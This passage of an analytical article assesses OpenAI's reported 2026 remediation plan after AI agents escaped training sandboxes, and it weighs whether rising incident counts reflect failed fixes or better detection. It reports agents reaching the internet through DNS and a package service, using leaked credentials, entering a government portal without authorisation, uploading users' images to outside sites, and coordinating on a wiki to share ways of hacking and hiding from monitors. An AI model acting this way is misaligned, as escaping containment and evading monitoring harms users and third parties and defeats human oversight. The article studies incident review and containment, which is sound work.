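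Software companies have published even less. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, sets deadlines of four or eight weeks for its most important post-mortem actions. But there seems to be no independent study of what share of such actions companies complete, let alone how many prevent another outage.

Counting serious incidents before and after a review rarely shows whether the review worked, because there are so few incidents. If a company averages four a year, it would have two or fewer in the year after a review about 24% of the time even if the review achieved nothing. AI companies have an advantage over hospitals because they can often test a remedy by replay, though only in the situations they think of.

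### OpenAI's plan of action

The plan OpenAI published in August 2026 after the Hugging Face breach contains more strong actions than a typical hospital review. The ratings below use the hospital hierarchy and are a matter of judgement.

| Remedy | Strength | State in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the package service from the agents' environment, block the hacking test, and lock away the main model | Strong | Done in July |
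| Block high-risk agents from the internet, with separate controls on each virtual machine and on the wider cluster | Strong, if it covers every route | Under way |
| Monitor chains of thought and page staff at any hour | Intermediate | Required when the most capable models use tools in training or tests |
| Pause the activity if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Weak, since it relies on staff | In force |
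| Stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page | Intermediate or strong | In development |
| Reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible | Intermediate | Under way |
| Define what staff must escalate and who can stop or restart a run | Weak | In development |

Practical commitment from leaders is also a strong action under the guideline. OpenAI paused some of its training, at what it describes as significant cost. One unnamed source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* said the company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. The warnings in that article were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's technology, but better internal security should help contain agents too.

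The published plan does not name owners or deadlines, though OpenAI may have set them internally. OpenAI decides case by case whether to switch models back on, subject to monitoring, review, and restrictions on the environment, network and prompts. The plan does not specify a test result that would permit a restart, such as how many attempted escapes the new environment must withstand, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI restarted the models too early.

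### Incidents found after the plan

OpenAI also began searching its old logs for other incidents. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face breach the most severe case it has found.

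Many of the other incidents were less sophisticated. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* describes agents that logged in with credentials left exposed online, got around subscription barriers, opened internal files, and posted spam on public wikis. Some entered text that websites treated as a command. In at least 53 cases, an agent uploaded a ChatGPT user's image to an outside image-hosting site. The users had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, but not to upload their images to other sites.

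In June an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the date as 18 June. OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. The authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data.

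Outsiders drew attention to another case, in which agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months (Fortune, 2026). The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits, in which agents shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI responded that it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

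The first serious test of the August plan came on 20 September. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and got around the network restrictions by reaching a public chatbot through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. Mediafax reports that monitoring software detected the access about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

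OpenAI then found that other agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that its monitors had underrated the severity of some of these cases. OpenAI had also misinterpreted some alerts by assuming that an agent had not got out if it didn't receive the information it requested, even though the agent had sent requests to outside services. OpenAI added two independent blocks and retired the model from training.

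In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October without internet access, after OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack the new environments. The agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws the agents found.

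### Inadequate remedies or better detection

The growing number of incidents could mean that the remedies failed, or that OpenAI was finally noticing what its agents had been doing for months. The second explanation is more convincing for most of the incidents in the log review. The Australian access and the wiki edits in June happened before the August plan, so they can't count as failures of it.

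Better monitoring can make the number of reported incidents rise even as the actual number falls. Suppose agents cause 500 incidents in the spring and monitors catch 20%, so the company reports 100. If remedies cut incidents to 200 in the autumn, but the monitors now catch 80%, the company reports 160. Anyone who sees only the reports will conclude that the problem has worsened.

The September incident supports both readings. Detection took about 15 minutes, whereas in July agents had regained internet access 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. That is a big improvement, although the two escapes used different routes. But containment failed again because the internet restriction, though a strong type of remedy, had left a route open. Stopping the run also took far longer than the plan's 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts. It is unclear whether OpenAI classed this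 alert among them, but the procedure was too slow in either case.

OpenAI's use of AI agents to look for more routes was sensible, because they found flaws that people had missed, but it doesn't show that none remain. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

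To separate the two readings, OpenAI would have to publish when each incident happened, how many runs it searched, and what the same monitor finds in logs from before and after the plan. California's lawsuit alleges that the company admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that cites NBC News. Even a complete list of those incidents would not show whether the rate was falling without dates and the number of runs.

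Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has started a pilot in which outside researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce can examine experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material. Even with these limits, the access could be enough to check whether particular fixes work.

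### Why lessons stay local

Lessons about ordinary software flaws spread fairly well between companies. When OpenAI found flaws in its package service, it reported them to the supplier, JFrog, which could patch them for other customers. At least one received a CVE number, which security teams use to look up known flaws. But no supplier can patch agents' tendency to pool their work when tasks are impossible, and there is no identifier for it that other companies would search for.

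Trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits also discourage companies from sharing such lessons. Another company may decide that a lesson doesn't apply because its own agents are too different. OpenAI acknowledged in its statement to Engadget that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment. It has since introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

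Shared databases fill part of this gap. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news. Sidhu and colleagues value these databases because they can reveal harms that a company's own monitoring misses, put pressure on developers, and provide evidence for forecasts. A team about to launch a benefits system can also look up what went wrong with earlier ones, and a team about to launch an agent could use METR's catalogue in the same way.

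Combining the databases or calculating rates from them is harder. The AI Incident Database includes alleged near harms, while the OECD's monitor uses a definition based on actual harm, so a near miss may appear only in the first. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. Sidhu and colleagues point out that researchers have not settled whether one faulty model that harms many people counts as one incident or many. The databases also depend heavily on news articles, and journalists rarely establish a technical cause or return a year later to check the repair.

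These databases also don't require anyone to respond to an entry. A shared AI database could copy the NTSB by addressing each recommendation to a named organisation, publishing the reply, and keeping the entry open until someone has verified the fix. That would take expert staff and probably some legal authority, which a site that collects news reports doesn't have.
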